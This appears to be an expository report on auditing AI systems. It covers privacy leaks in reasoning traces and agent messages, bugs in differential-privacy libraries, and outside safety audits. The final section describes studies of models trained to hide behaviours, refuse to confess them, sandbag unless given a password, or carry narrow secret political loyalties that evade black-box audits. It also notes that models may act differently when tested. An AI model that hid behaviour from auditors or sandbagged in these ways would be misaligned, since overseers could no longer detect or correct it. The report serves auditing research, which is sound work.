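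Answers can also reveal protected data without containing it. When the user asked whether the target had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of people who did not. The model looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding whether to refuse. If half of all patients had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that a particular patient had one from 50% to 75%. A search for names, numbers and diagnoses would not flag any of these refusals.

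The rates for traces are less certain than those for answers. Two language models used as judges agreed with the automatic checks on about 95% of answers, but on only 74% and 85% of traces. Agreement on traces was lower partly because the judges counted mentions that the checks are designed to exclude, such as a diagnosis the user had already named.

### Conclusions drawn from several tools

A model can infer a sensitive fact that appears in none of the material it receives. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that prepares an expense report for a user's manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact entry showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then tells the manager that the user may be looking for another job, although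 the expense report did not require this information.

They built 1,000 tasks of this kind, in which no single tool result supports the sensitive conclusion but several together do. Four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash, completed them with reasoning switched on. The 4,000 pairs of traces and answers divide as follows:

| | Trace leaks | Trace does not leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer leaks** | 2,855 | 402 |
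| **Answer does not leak** | 440 | 303 |

In 11% of all pairs, the conclusion appeared only in the trace. An auditor who checked only answers would miss 440 of the 3,697 leaking pairs, or 12%. One who checked only traces would miss 402, or 11%, so an auditor needs to check both. The high totals do not show how often such leaks occur in ordinary use, because Qiao and colleagues designed every task to make such a conclusion possible.

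### Messages between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures leaks between agents using 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a "vault" of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needs three. Five models ran the scenarios, both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker. This produced 4,979 usable execution traces, which record complete runs and include much more than a model's reasoning.

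The benchmark can record seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and files. Only three of them were measured at scale:

| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

Single agents leaked in 43.2% of final outputs, so dividing the work made the outputs cleaner while most of the two-agent runs leaked internally.

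The paper's headline is that output-only audits "miss 41.7% of violations". The number comes from 2,076 runs in which the output was clean but a message or the memory leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues divided it by all 4,979 runs, including those with no leak at all. About 3,430 runs leaked somewhere, so an output-only audit would miss about 60% of the leaking runs. The correction also changes how the models compare:

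| Model | Output leaks, % of all runs | Only internal leaks, % of all runs | Leaking runs missed by an output-only audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 24.8 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 59.6 | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9 | 41.3 | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 48.7 | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2 | 34.2 | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least overall and also has the lowest figure by the paper's own measure, but an audit of outputs alone would miss a larger share of its leaks than of any other model's. Outputs with fewer leaks may reveal less about what a model's agents send one another.

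Leaks in messages occurred in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% to 70.6% of runs with one, so attacks do not explain them. El Yagoubi and colleagues found a rate of 28% to 35% in a smaller test of four agent frameworks, and they attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to attacks. Their breakdown contradicts this, and the difference remains unexplained.

All five models date from 2024. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) repeat the 41.7% headline figure but also report newer data of their own, collected mainly with the open model Qwen3-32B. They took 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios and varied the number of agents and who could message whom. At least one unauthorised disclosure occurred in 61% to 63% of scenarios, whatever the arrangement. Adding agents mainly changed where the data went. Without an attack, protected data reached an added agent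 in 35% of scenarios with one coordinator and six workers, and in 50% with a seven-agent hierarchy.

Part of that increase follows from the definition. Ogundoyin and Ikram did not authorise the added agents to receive any protected data, whereas a hospital that added a billing agent would presumably let it see bills. The choice of software framework also changed leakage by a factor of 150. The study suggests that the problem did not end with the 2024 models. However, Qwen3-32B is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so its results are little guide to their leakage rates.

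Models may leak more information when they write to other software. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested four models from 2024 with the same records and rules, changing only the description of the recipient. In plain text, 94.8% of responses leaked when the recipient was an AI agent, compared with 83.3% when it was a human user. The difference almost disappeared when the models had to write in JSON, a structured data format. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, describing the recipient as a human software engineer also increased leakage, and the results were too close to those for the AI agent to tell apart. The technical setting may therefore matter more than whether the recipient is a machine. A similar follow-up with Llama 3.3 70B found no significant effect.

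Checking each message separately may not be enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that a sequence of agents can leak a lot even when each agent stays within its own privacy limit. Ogundoyin and Ikram searched their runs for private facts that someone could reconstruct from text that did not state them. They confirmed none in the 179,098 cases they examined, which included pairs of channels and pairs of agents. In the expense-report type of task, however, models pieced such facts together most of the time. The scenarios probably explain the difference, since Qiao and colleagues made sure that the pieces were sufficient and gave them all to one agent. A hospital would have to test whether this happens with the kinds of records its own agents handle.

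### Data minimisation or confidentiality

Auditors can reasonably disagree about whether a message between two of the hospital's own agents can be a leak. Data minimisation, a principle of European data protection law, says that an organisation should use and share only the personal data a task requires, so any unneeded field in a message is a violation. Under confidentiality, a leak occurs only when someone outside the trusted group obtains the data.

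El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between sharing more than the task needs (oversharing), the added risk this creates, and an actual breach. Their benchmark mainly measures oversharing, so the 68.8% should not be cited as the share of runs in which an outsider learned something. The figure may also overstate oversharing, because the paper allows agents to send each other the fields a task needs in one place, but treats everything in the vault as forbidden in internal messages in another.

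*Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) counts any personal data from the prompt that a model restates in its reasoning or answer, regardless of who can read the logs. Ogundoyin and Ikram instead ask whether the recipient had permission.

Anna's booking shows why this choice matters. Suppose the coordinating agent sends the scheduling agent her name, her preferred times and her HIV diagnosis, although the scheduling agent needs only her name and times. The scheduling agent finds a slot, and the final answer reads "Your appointment is on Tuesday at 10." The hospital runs both agents, and only staff who are already allowed to read Anna's file can open the logs.

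| What the auditor checks | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | pass | the answer does not mention the diagnosis |
| Confidentiality in every channel | pass | no outsider can see the message |
| Permission of each recipient | depends | the hospital may or may not allow its scheduling agent to see diagnoses |
| Data minimisation | fail | booking the appointment did not require the diagnosis |

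The same message would also fail the confidentiality audit if an outside company ran the scheduling agent and had no right to see diagnoses. A message containing only Anna's name and preferred times would pass a check for unneeded fields, but it would still fail the confidentiality audit if a stranger could read the log.

Oversharing is worth measuring even when every agent is trusted, because nobody knows in advance which log an attacker will reach, and a diagnosis can't leak from a log that doesn't contain it. But a simple count of violations doesn't distinguish between a diagnosis passed between two programs on the hospital's server and one sent to an outside company. An auditor should therefore record who can read each channel and how long the text is kept, and report unneeded sharing separately from disclosure to outsiders.

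The two standards also require different fixes. Restricting access to the logs and hiding the reasoning can prevent a breach of confidentiality, but the unneeded diagnosis stays in the message. To meet the minimisation standard, the hospital must change what its agents send. Filtering final outputs does not help with this. In one AgentLeak test, such a filter cut output leaks from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A prototype that also filtered messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

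A filter that takes the recipient into account can preserve more useful information than one that removes all the private data it detects. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that removes protected data only when the recipient lacks permission. In their test, it cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3% and kept 94.1% of the permitted sharing. Removing all detected private data cut unauthorised disclosure to 28.3% but kept only 20.5% of the permitted sharing. The detector had failed to recognise the data in 95.5% of the disclosures that got past the recipient-based filter, so better detection would help more than refining the permission rules further.

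## Testing a pipeline component by component

Annamalai and colleagues want audits of differential privacy to be efficient and tight as well as end-to-end. An efficient audit runs the pipeline only once or twice. A tight audit measures an ε close to the one that theory guarantees. In the 45 papers they reviewed, audits met all three aims only for simple procedures, such as adding Gaussian noise to a single result. Audits of DP-SGD have had to give up at least one:

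| What the auditor tests | Efficient | End-to-end | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on a single result | yes | yes | yes |
| DP-SGD, each step separately, in two training runs | yes | no | yes |
| DP-SGD, final model only, in one training run | yes | yes | no |
| DP-SGD for logistic regression, in many training runs | no | yes | yes |

One-run audits of DP-SGD measure an ε well below the proved one, even when the adversary sees every step and inserts gradients. The best measured about 4.5 when the proved ε was 8. Some end-to-end audits look tighter than they are because of how the auditors chose the threshold. When Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed one nearly tight result with a valid method, the lower bound fell by 74% at a proved ε of 1 and by 12% at a proved ε of 10.

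### Why it is hard to test the whole pipeline

In an ordinary end-to-end audit, each run gives the auditor one observation, and detecting a small leak takes many observations. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, note that an earlier tool used about 100 million samples to audit simple noise-adding procedures. That many samples is feasible when each is one noisy number, but not when each is a trained model. Tramèr and colleagues trained two small digit classifiers a minute on one graphics processor, and at that rate 100 million would take 95 years. Lu, Munoz and colleagues used only 10,000 training runs per dataset for simple models and 500 for DP-SGD.

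A fault in a single step can also be hard to detect in a long pipeline. Suppose ten steps each have a claimed ε of 0.1, for a total of 1, and a bug doubles the privacy loss of one step to 0.2. The total rises only to 1.1. To refute the claim, an end-to-end audit would have to show that the pipeline leaks more than 1, which requires a nearly perfect attack on all ten steps at once. An auditor who tests the faulty step alone is looking for a leak twice as large as that step's claim allows.

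Even a successful end-to-end audit does not locate the fault. Tramèr and colleagues trained 200,000 models to show that the code leaked too much, but they found the cause only by inspecting the code. They then proposed a check that would have exposed the fault without any attack. If one record can change a batch's gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B records cannot be longer than B·s. The faulty code assumed s = 0.01/4,096 for each layer of the network and used batches of 4,096 records, so no layer's gradient should have been longer than 0.01, but the actual gradients were. With the correct s of 0.01, the limit is about 41 and the code passes.

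### Recording one run and replaying it

Cebere, Erb and colleagues generalized this kind of check in a record-and-replay test published in February 2026. They call it gray-box because the auditor sees the order in which the code runs, the values it passes to each noise-adding step and the state of the random number generator, but not the inside of the noise-adding steps. The method relies on the usual structure of DP software, in which ordinary code prepares the input for a noise-adding step, handles the output and passes it to the next step. Most faults are in this ordinary code.

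Each noise-adding step has a declared sensitivity, the most that one record is supposed to change its input. The auditor tests the pipeline in three stages:

1. **Record.** Run the pipeline on a dataset D. At every noise-adding step, save the type of step, its settings, its input, its output and the state of the random number generator.
2. **Replay.** Run the pipeline on a neighbouring dataset D′. At every noise-adding step, check that the type and settings match the recording, save the new input, and return the *old* output instead of drawing new noise.
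3. **Compare.** Measure how far each step's input moved between the two runs. If it moved further than the declared sensitivity, the step adds too little noise.

The old outputs are necessary because later code may legitimately depend on them. Suppose a hospital's program publishes a noisy patient count and then uses that count to decide how many age groups to report. Two ordinary runs could produce different counts and different numbers of groups without any fault, since the decision is post-processing. But if both runs receive the same noisy count and still choose different numbers of groups, the program has read the patient table directly. Restoring the random number generator's state rules out chance differences, such as different random batches.

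The paper's example is a program that counts records, multiplies the count by 2 and adds Laplace noise, with a claimed ε of 1. With three records, the noise-adding step receives 6, and the recorded output might be 6.8. With four records, the step receives 8, and the replay returns 6.8 again. The two inputs differ by 2, but the programmer declared a sensitivity of 1, which is correct only for the count before doubling.

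The scale of Laplace noise is the declared sensitivity divided by ε, so here it is 1. At that scale, moving the centre of the distribution by 2 can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e². For example, the probability of an output of 6 or less is 50% with three records and 6.8% with four. The ratio is 7.4, but the maximum under the claimed ε of 1 is 2.7, so the true ε is 2. If the programmer declares a sensitivity of 2, the noise scale doubles and the claim of ε = 1 becomes correct.

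An end-to-end audit could also refute this claim with a few hundred runs on each dataset, because the program is so short. Record-and-replay auditing needs one run on each dataset and identifies the faulty step.

The tool can also check values that a developer marks as independent of the data, such as the multiplier in the example. If the program had calculated the multiplier from the records and got a different value on D′, the replay would have stopped with an error.

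### Steps that nobody has vetted

Comparing inputs is enough only if the noise-adding steps work correctly. For steps that nobody has vetted, Cebere and colleagues add a statistical test. The recording contains the step's inputs on D and D′, so the auditor can run just that step many times on each input. Cebere and colleagues say a few thousand samples are enough for a step that outputs a single number.

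The samples serve to estimate the step's privacy loss distribution. If M is the step and o one of its outputs, the privacy loss is

L(o) = ln(Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o]),

with densities in place of probabilities if the output is continuous. The privacy loss distribution is the distribution of L(o) when o comes from a run on D. It describes how often losses of each size occur, which a single ε does not.

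If the steps use independent noise, their losses add up, so an auditor can combine the distributions into one for the whole run. For example, a step might report a private yes-or-no answer correctly 55% of the time. Its loss is ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, when the report is correct, and about −0.2 when it is wrong. Adding the ε values of 100 such reports about the same answer gives ε = 20, but the loss reaches 20 only if all 100 reports are correct. The combined distribution has a mean and a standard deviation of about 2, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ its ε is about 9.8.

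Cebere and colleagues estimate the privacy loss distribution of an unvetted step by training a classifier to tell the step's outputs on D from those on D′. They convert the classifier's error rates at different thresholds into the distribution, then combine it with the exact distributions of the trusted steps. This gives a single ε for the recorded run at a chosen δ.

Unlike the estimates from the audits described earlier, this ε is not a lower bound. A poor classifier makes the leak look smaller, the conversion rounds losses up, and the published procedure includes no confidence interval. A correct step that uses its full privacy budget could therefore fail the test by chance. The calculation also assumes that the noise in each step is independent, so a pipeline that used the same noise in two steps might pass every separate test and still reveal a record exactly.

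### Bugs in twelve libraries

Cebere and colleagues audited parts of 12 open-source DP libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. Their summary table marks only 12 faults, in eight libraries, and they say that one of these, in SmartNoise SQL, is not a leak. The code that adds up privacy losses there uses 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ) in one formula, which makes one term about 93 times too large at δ = 10⁻⁵. The software then falls back on a more cautious formula and overstates the loss.

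The fault in diffprivlib, IBM's library, is more serious. Its linear regression must add noise in proportion to the largest possible square of each feature, which depends on the feature's lower and upper limits, but the code uses the lower limit twice. For a feature that ranges from 0 to 100, the largest square is 10,000, but the code calculates 0 and adds no noise.

In the SmartNoise SDK, a function for computing covariances caps extreme values and declares the correct sensitivity for the capped table, but then computes the covariances from the original table. Suppose the function caps ages at 100, but a typing error lists one patient's age as 1,000. The square of that age is 1,000,000, while the noise is meant to hide a square of at most 10,000.

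Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, divides each noisy gradient sum by an expected batch size that it calculates from the exact number of records. With batches of about ten, 100 records give a divisor of 10, but 99 give 9 because the code rounds down. The same gradient sum then moves the weights 11% further. This leaks information about the number of records, which is private under the add/remove convention, though the leak matters mainly for small datasets. Cebere reported a similar problem to the Opacus developers in 2022.

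The other faults were:

| Library and function | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Private-PGM, JAM | subtracts two values that can each move by 2 in opposite directions, but declares a sensitivity below 4 | too little noise |
| MOSTLY AI, numeric columns | runs two noise-adding steps at ε each but counts only one | a loss of 2ε, reported as ε |
| MOSTLY AI, choice of steps | uses exact statistics to decide which steps to run | the choice reveals private information |
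| Synthcity, PrivBayes | calculates a noise scale of zero for some settings | exact values released |
| Synthcity, PrivBayes | makes a private choice, then checks the exact score of the chosen option | the score affects the result without any noise |
| diffprivlib, logistic regression | reads the list of possible labels from the data | a rare label reveals that somebody has it |
| dpmm, PrivBayes and AIM | reads each column's largest value from the data | an extreme value can reveal a record |

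JAM's original research code declared the correct sensitivity of 4. Developers seem to have introduced the mistake when they moved the code into the Private-PGM package, so a test that runs after every change could have caught it. Maintainers of several audited libraries have since agreed to include record-and-replay tests in their automatic checks.

Cebere and colleagues also tried infinite values and NaN ("not a number"). Seven of the ten implementations they tested mishandled at least one of these. For example, a program that replaces any value above 100 with 100 lets NaN through, because the comparison "NaN > 100" is false. The whole sum then becomes NaN and stays NaN after noise is added, so anyone who sees the result knows that the record is in the data.

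Other audits have also found serious faults. Lu, Munoz and colleagues found that diffprivlib's Naive Bayes classifier released noisy counts for each class but forced them to add up to the exact number of records, so anyone who added them up could tell whether the dataset had gained a record. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) reports that essentially all DP libraries underestimated how much one person could change a sum, because computer arithmetic differs from the arithmetic in the proofs. For example, a signed 8-bit integer can hold values only up to 127, and adding 1 to 127 may produce −128. One record then changes the sum by 255 instead of 1. *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework* (Chourasia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports bugs and misconfigurations in the software Apple uses to protect analytics data from its devices.

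### What a clean replay can miss

A replay tests one pair of datasets and one path through the code. The synthetic tables in these audits were small, for instance 200 records with two columns. A fault that appears only when a column has thousands of different values could easily escape such a test. Replays can also miss rare random faults. If a faulty branch of the code runs once in 10,000 times, the auditor needs about 30,000 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

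Cebere and colleagues say they stopped auditing each implementation when they found a bug. A library with one listed bug may have several more, so the libraries shouldn't be ranked by number of bugs. The results are also weak evidence of how common bugs are in DP software generally, because the auditors tested only selected functions.

Developers must mark the noise-adding steps and the values that should not depend on the data. If they overlook a value that does not affect any later step's type, settings or input, the replay may miss the leak. The method can also flag a private value that the program reads but that never affects the output. Reading such a value is still bad practice, but it does not reveal anything about a patient.

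The combined ε can also be too high. If a hospital computes one statistic for each of ten wards and no patient appears in more than one, only one step counts towards each patient's total privacy loss, but the tool adds up the losses from all ten.

The auditor also needs the source code and control over the random numbers. This rules out systems that get their random numbers from special hardware, unless the auditor can substitute another source for them. It also excluded Tumult Analytics, a DP library that spreads its computations over many machines. A regulator who can only query the hospital's model cannot use the method.

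Even vetted noise-adding steps can be faulty. In *Tiny bits matter*, Desfontaines describes attacks that exploit the limited precision of computer numbers, and found vulnerabilities in diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. A computer can store only certain numbers, so the last digits of a noisy result may reveal which true values could have produced it. Testing the step separately by sampling its outputs might not expose this flaw, because a simple classifier could miss a pattern in the last digits.

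The method is designed to catch honest mistakes. Its recording functions run only during tests, so a dishonest developer could pass the audit with one version of the code and deploy another.

### Proving that the code is private

Formal verification can cover every dataset and every path through the code. In specialised languages such as Fuzz and Duet, the compiler tracks how much one record can change each value and rejects a program that adds too little noise for its claimed ε. It would reject the doubled count declared to have sensitivity 1. However, developers have to rewrite their pipelines in these languages, which few Python teams will do. Annamalai and colleagues add that such languages assume the basic noise-adding steps are correct and handle algorithms as complex as DP-SGD poorly.

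Researchers have started to verify those basic steps too. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a set of proofs and programs in the proof-checking language Lean. It proves composition rules for two common versions of DP and shows that its programs draw whole-number Laplace and Gaussian noise from the correct distributions. People who use such code in a pipeline can rely on proofs that its noise-adding steps are correct. The code that Lean produced for Gaussian noise was also faster than an earlier implementation. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) uses another proof checker to verify the theory of Rényi DP, which is useful for adding up privacy losses over many steps.

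New algorithms can come with checked proofs from the start. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) includes a Lean proof that its method for answering statistical queries is private. The proof covers the algorithm in the paper, so software based on it could still have bugs.

Proofs of this kind are becoming easier to produce because AI can write them. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an AI agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, an expert-written library for verifying software, without expert help. The proof checker rejects incorrect proofs, so nobody has to trust the agent. People still have to check that the theorem describes the deployed program and uses the right definition of neighbouring datasets. *DPrivBench* (2026) is a benchmark for a less rigorous approach, in which a language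 model reads a description of an algorithm and judges whether it satisfies a claimed guarantee, with no proof checker to verify the judgement.

Some libraries aim to make programs correct by construction. OpenDP and Tumult Analytics provide vetted operations and automatically calculate the sensitivity of any combination of them. If a program doubles a count, the library doubles the sensitivity, so the programmer does not have to adjust it by hand. Cebere and colleagues recommend using these libraries wherever possible, and found no faults in the two OpenDP functions they audited. But vetted operations can still contain errors, as the precision attacks on OpenDP showed, and moving an existing pipeline to such a library can require a lot of rewriting. The library also cannot protect data that the pipeline reads outside it, for example to remove duplicates beforehand.

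### Proving that the stated algorithm ran

Patients and regulators usually have no way to check which code a hospital ran. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that black-box auditing, which inspects only the released model, cannot establish any differential privacy guarantee. A dishonest trainer could build in a leak that such an audit would not detect. An outsider who wants more assurance needs evidence about the training itself.

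A zero-knowledge proof can provide this evidence. It shows cryptographically that a computation followed certain rules, while keeping the computation's private inputs secret. *Confidential-DPproof* applies such proofs to DP-SGD, including its random batches and noise, so that an auditor can check the training without seeing the data or the model. In one experiment, it certified ε = 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy, and the training took about 100 hours. Private training on CIFAR-10 alone reaches only about 60% accuracy near ε = 1, so the model probably relied on features learned from other data, and the certificate would not cover that data.

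Such proofs vary in how much computation they take. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a test with a small image classifier in which the computation took 1.5 seconds, generating the proof took 16.7 seconds and checking it took an auditor 1.2 seconds. *Efficient Public Verification* gives a method whose proofs take less computation to check than the training takes to run, but only for convex losses. Instead of a zero-knowledge proof, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a protected area of an ordinary processor to monitor DP-SGD while it runs on graphics processors. This adds only a modest amount of computation, but the auditor has to trust the protected hardware.

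Cebere and colleagues point out that a proof of execution does not show that the algorithm satisfies its claimed ε. Suppose the hospital claims ε = 1 for an algorithm that doubles the patient count and adds Laplace noise of scale 1. The hospital can prove that it ran this algorithm, but the true ε is 2. A replay test would find the mistake before the hospital commits to the algorithm, and the cryptographic proof would then show that the hospital ran the corrected version.

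A proof of training also does not cover any data cleaning done before training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability* therefore proposes a chain of proofs in which training is only one link. To cover the claim about Anna's original record, the chain would have to start with the raw patient table and include every step that reads it.

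## Outside safety audits: levels of access and the system under test

Suppose the hospital buys a chatbot from an AI company instead of training its own model. It relies on the company's claims that the model will not help anyone build a weapon or attack other people's computers. Outside auditors can test such claims, but no formula defines "dangerous" or "misaligned" (pursuing goals the developers did not intend). Unlike a proof of differential privacy, a safety audit covers only what the auditors tried, on the version of the system the company gave them.

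### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read the final outputs will miss important failures. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Some harmful behaviour appears only after a trigger that ordinary tests don't contain. The outputs also don't reveal which part of a system produced them. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer.

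Casper and colleagues use "white-box" access to mean access to a model's weights, gradients and activations (the values a network computes while processing an input), along with the ability to fine-tune the model. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying changes blindly. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, came from doing this kind of calculation on an open model.

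Activations can help show that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Even-handed answers in a thousand test conversations would not rule out pandering in the next one. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had mentioned being conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering. But an auditor can try only some classifiers, and one may fail because it is too weak.

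Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore check what someone who stole the weights could do with it.

Casper and colleagues call access to documentation, code, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. These materials help auditors decide where to look. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows which tests the company ran can concentrate on those it left out.

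Companies worry that deeper access will cause their models to leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the weights through an interface that prevents copying, or having them work on the company's premises under strict confidentiality rules. On-site audits have a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. A secure interface is hard to design because some of the values an auditor might request could be used to reconstruct the weights.

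### Black-box access as the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Only the trained model shows how the released system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. They conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them send queries of their choice and see the outputs. Queries can also test situations that have not yet occurred, and the same test works on models with different internals.

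The more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system, which could hurt the company's competitive position or help attackers find weaknesses. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret. Audits that depend on a model's internals also need more expertise and have to change whenever the architecture does.

To decide how much further access an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a hypothesis test. Let g(f) measure by how much a system f breaks a rule, so that f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For a hiring tool that may favour one group by at most η,

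g(f) = |selection rate for group 1 − selection rate for group 2| − η.

If the law presumes compliance, the auditor needs enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the system complies, g(f) ≤ 0, so the company benefits from handing over as little as possible. If the law presumes non-compliance, the company must provide the evidence. New York City requires a "statistically significant" bias audit of automated hiring tools but does not specify which presumption applies.

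Queries work well for measuring rates like these, but less well when one rare failure could be catastrophic. If 3,000 random queries produce no harmful answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% for queries of that kind. A service that answers ten million queries a day could still produce almost 10,000 harmful answers in that time. The bound also does not apply to queries that an attacker designs.

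The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, for example because it cannot reveal a developer's intentions. But they go too far when they write that the results of black-box AI audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that a company that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

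### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can compare kinds of auditor access by training a flaw into a model and asking auditors who don't know the flaw to find it. In *AuditBench*, the largest such comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

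The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. Some of the added tools changed how it sampled text:

- prefilling, which forces the model's answer to begin with words the auditor chooses;
- user sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message;
- text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format.

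In the "scaffolded" versions, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and the agent received all the results.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| chat only | 35.5% |
| chat and one of the three sampling tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
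| chat and "honesty steering", which alters activations | 22.3% |

The white-box tools, which read or altered activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. Honesty steering did worst because models often admitted to misconduct they had never learned, so the agent pursued false leads.

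The best tool also depended on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks activations into readable features raised this to 8, and scaffolded text completion raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped detect another behaviour, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. User sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two models, which revealed it by generating users who worked at Anthropic.

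These results do not refute Casper and colleagues' argument. The agent often had useful evidence from a white-box tool but failed to draw the right conclusion, and a better auditor might have succeeded. The most successful "black-box" tools also involve removing the chat format or writing the start of the model's answer, which ordinary chat users cannot do. An auditor limited to the hospital's chatbot would be closer to the 35.5% case.

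The agent could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any matched, with no penalty for wrong ones, so the 58% is also not the share of audits that would reach the right verdict.

In two later studies, researchers had enough access to look inside a model or change it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a fine-tuning method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers chose these seven from 13 because they showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and far more often than an unmodified model. The result therefore applies to strong, reliable behaviours, and with only seven models, it is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65%.

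*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use, so it is especially relevant to a hospital. All three white-box methods helped an auditing agent find racial biases, but steering the activations lowered the recovery score for age biases by 0.21. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words.

False alarms matter as much as missed flaws, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured both. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, one team prepared five models. Two were made to sandbag, or hide an ability during a test, by performing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

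| What the auditing team could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| read transcripts, send prompts and examine activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| also train the models | a further 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because they imitated the real outputs of a weaker model. Classifiers trained on activations gave useful warnings, but the harmless models' odd behavior also triggered them.

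Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Five models and one auditing team are too few to establish a general success rate for either kind of access, but the experiment does show that auditors with deep access can still misjudge most of the models they examine.

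Auditors' knowledge can matter as much as the techniques they can use. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held certain extreme views. In conversations designed to trigger this behaviour, the three main models showed it about 70% of the time. Auditors tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, with 30 answers per technique.

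Auditors who did not know which politician a model favoured never detected its loyalty, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of answers for one model and less often for the others. Zero detections in 30 answers is weak evidence of a zero rate, since it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the same result recurred across five techniques and seven models.

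Access to the training data helped more. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had another model rate 100 random samples for suspicious content. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful, and when 3.1% was harmful, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These results are enough to start an investigation, although attackers may be able to write harmful training data that looks innocent. The study did not test white-box methods.

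### Four levels of assurance

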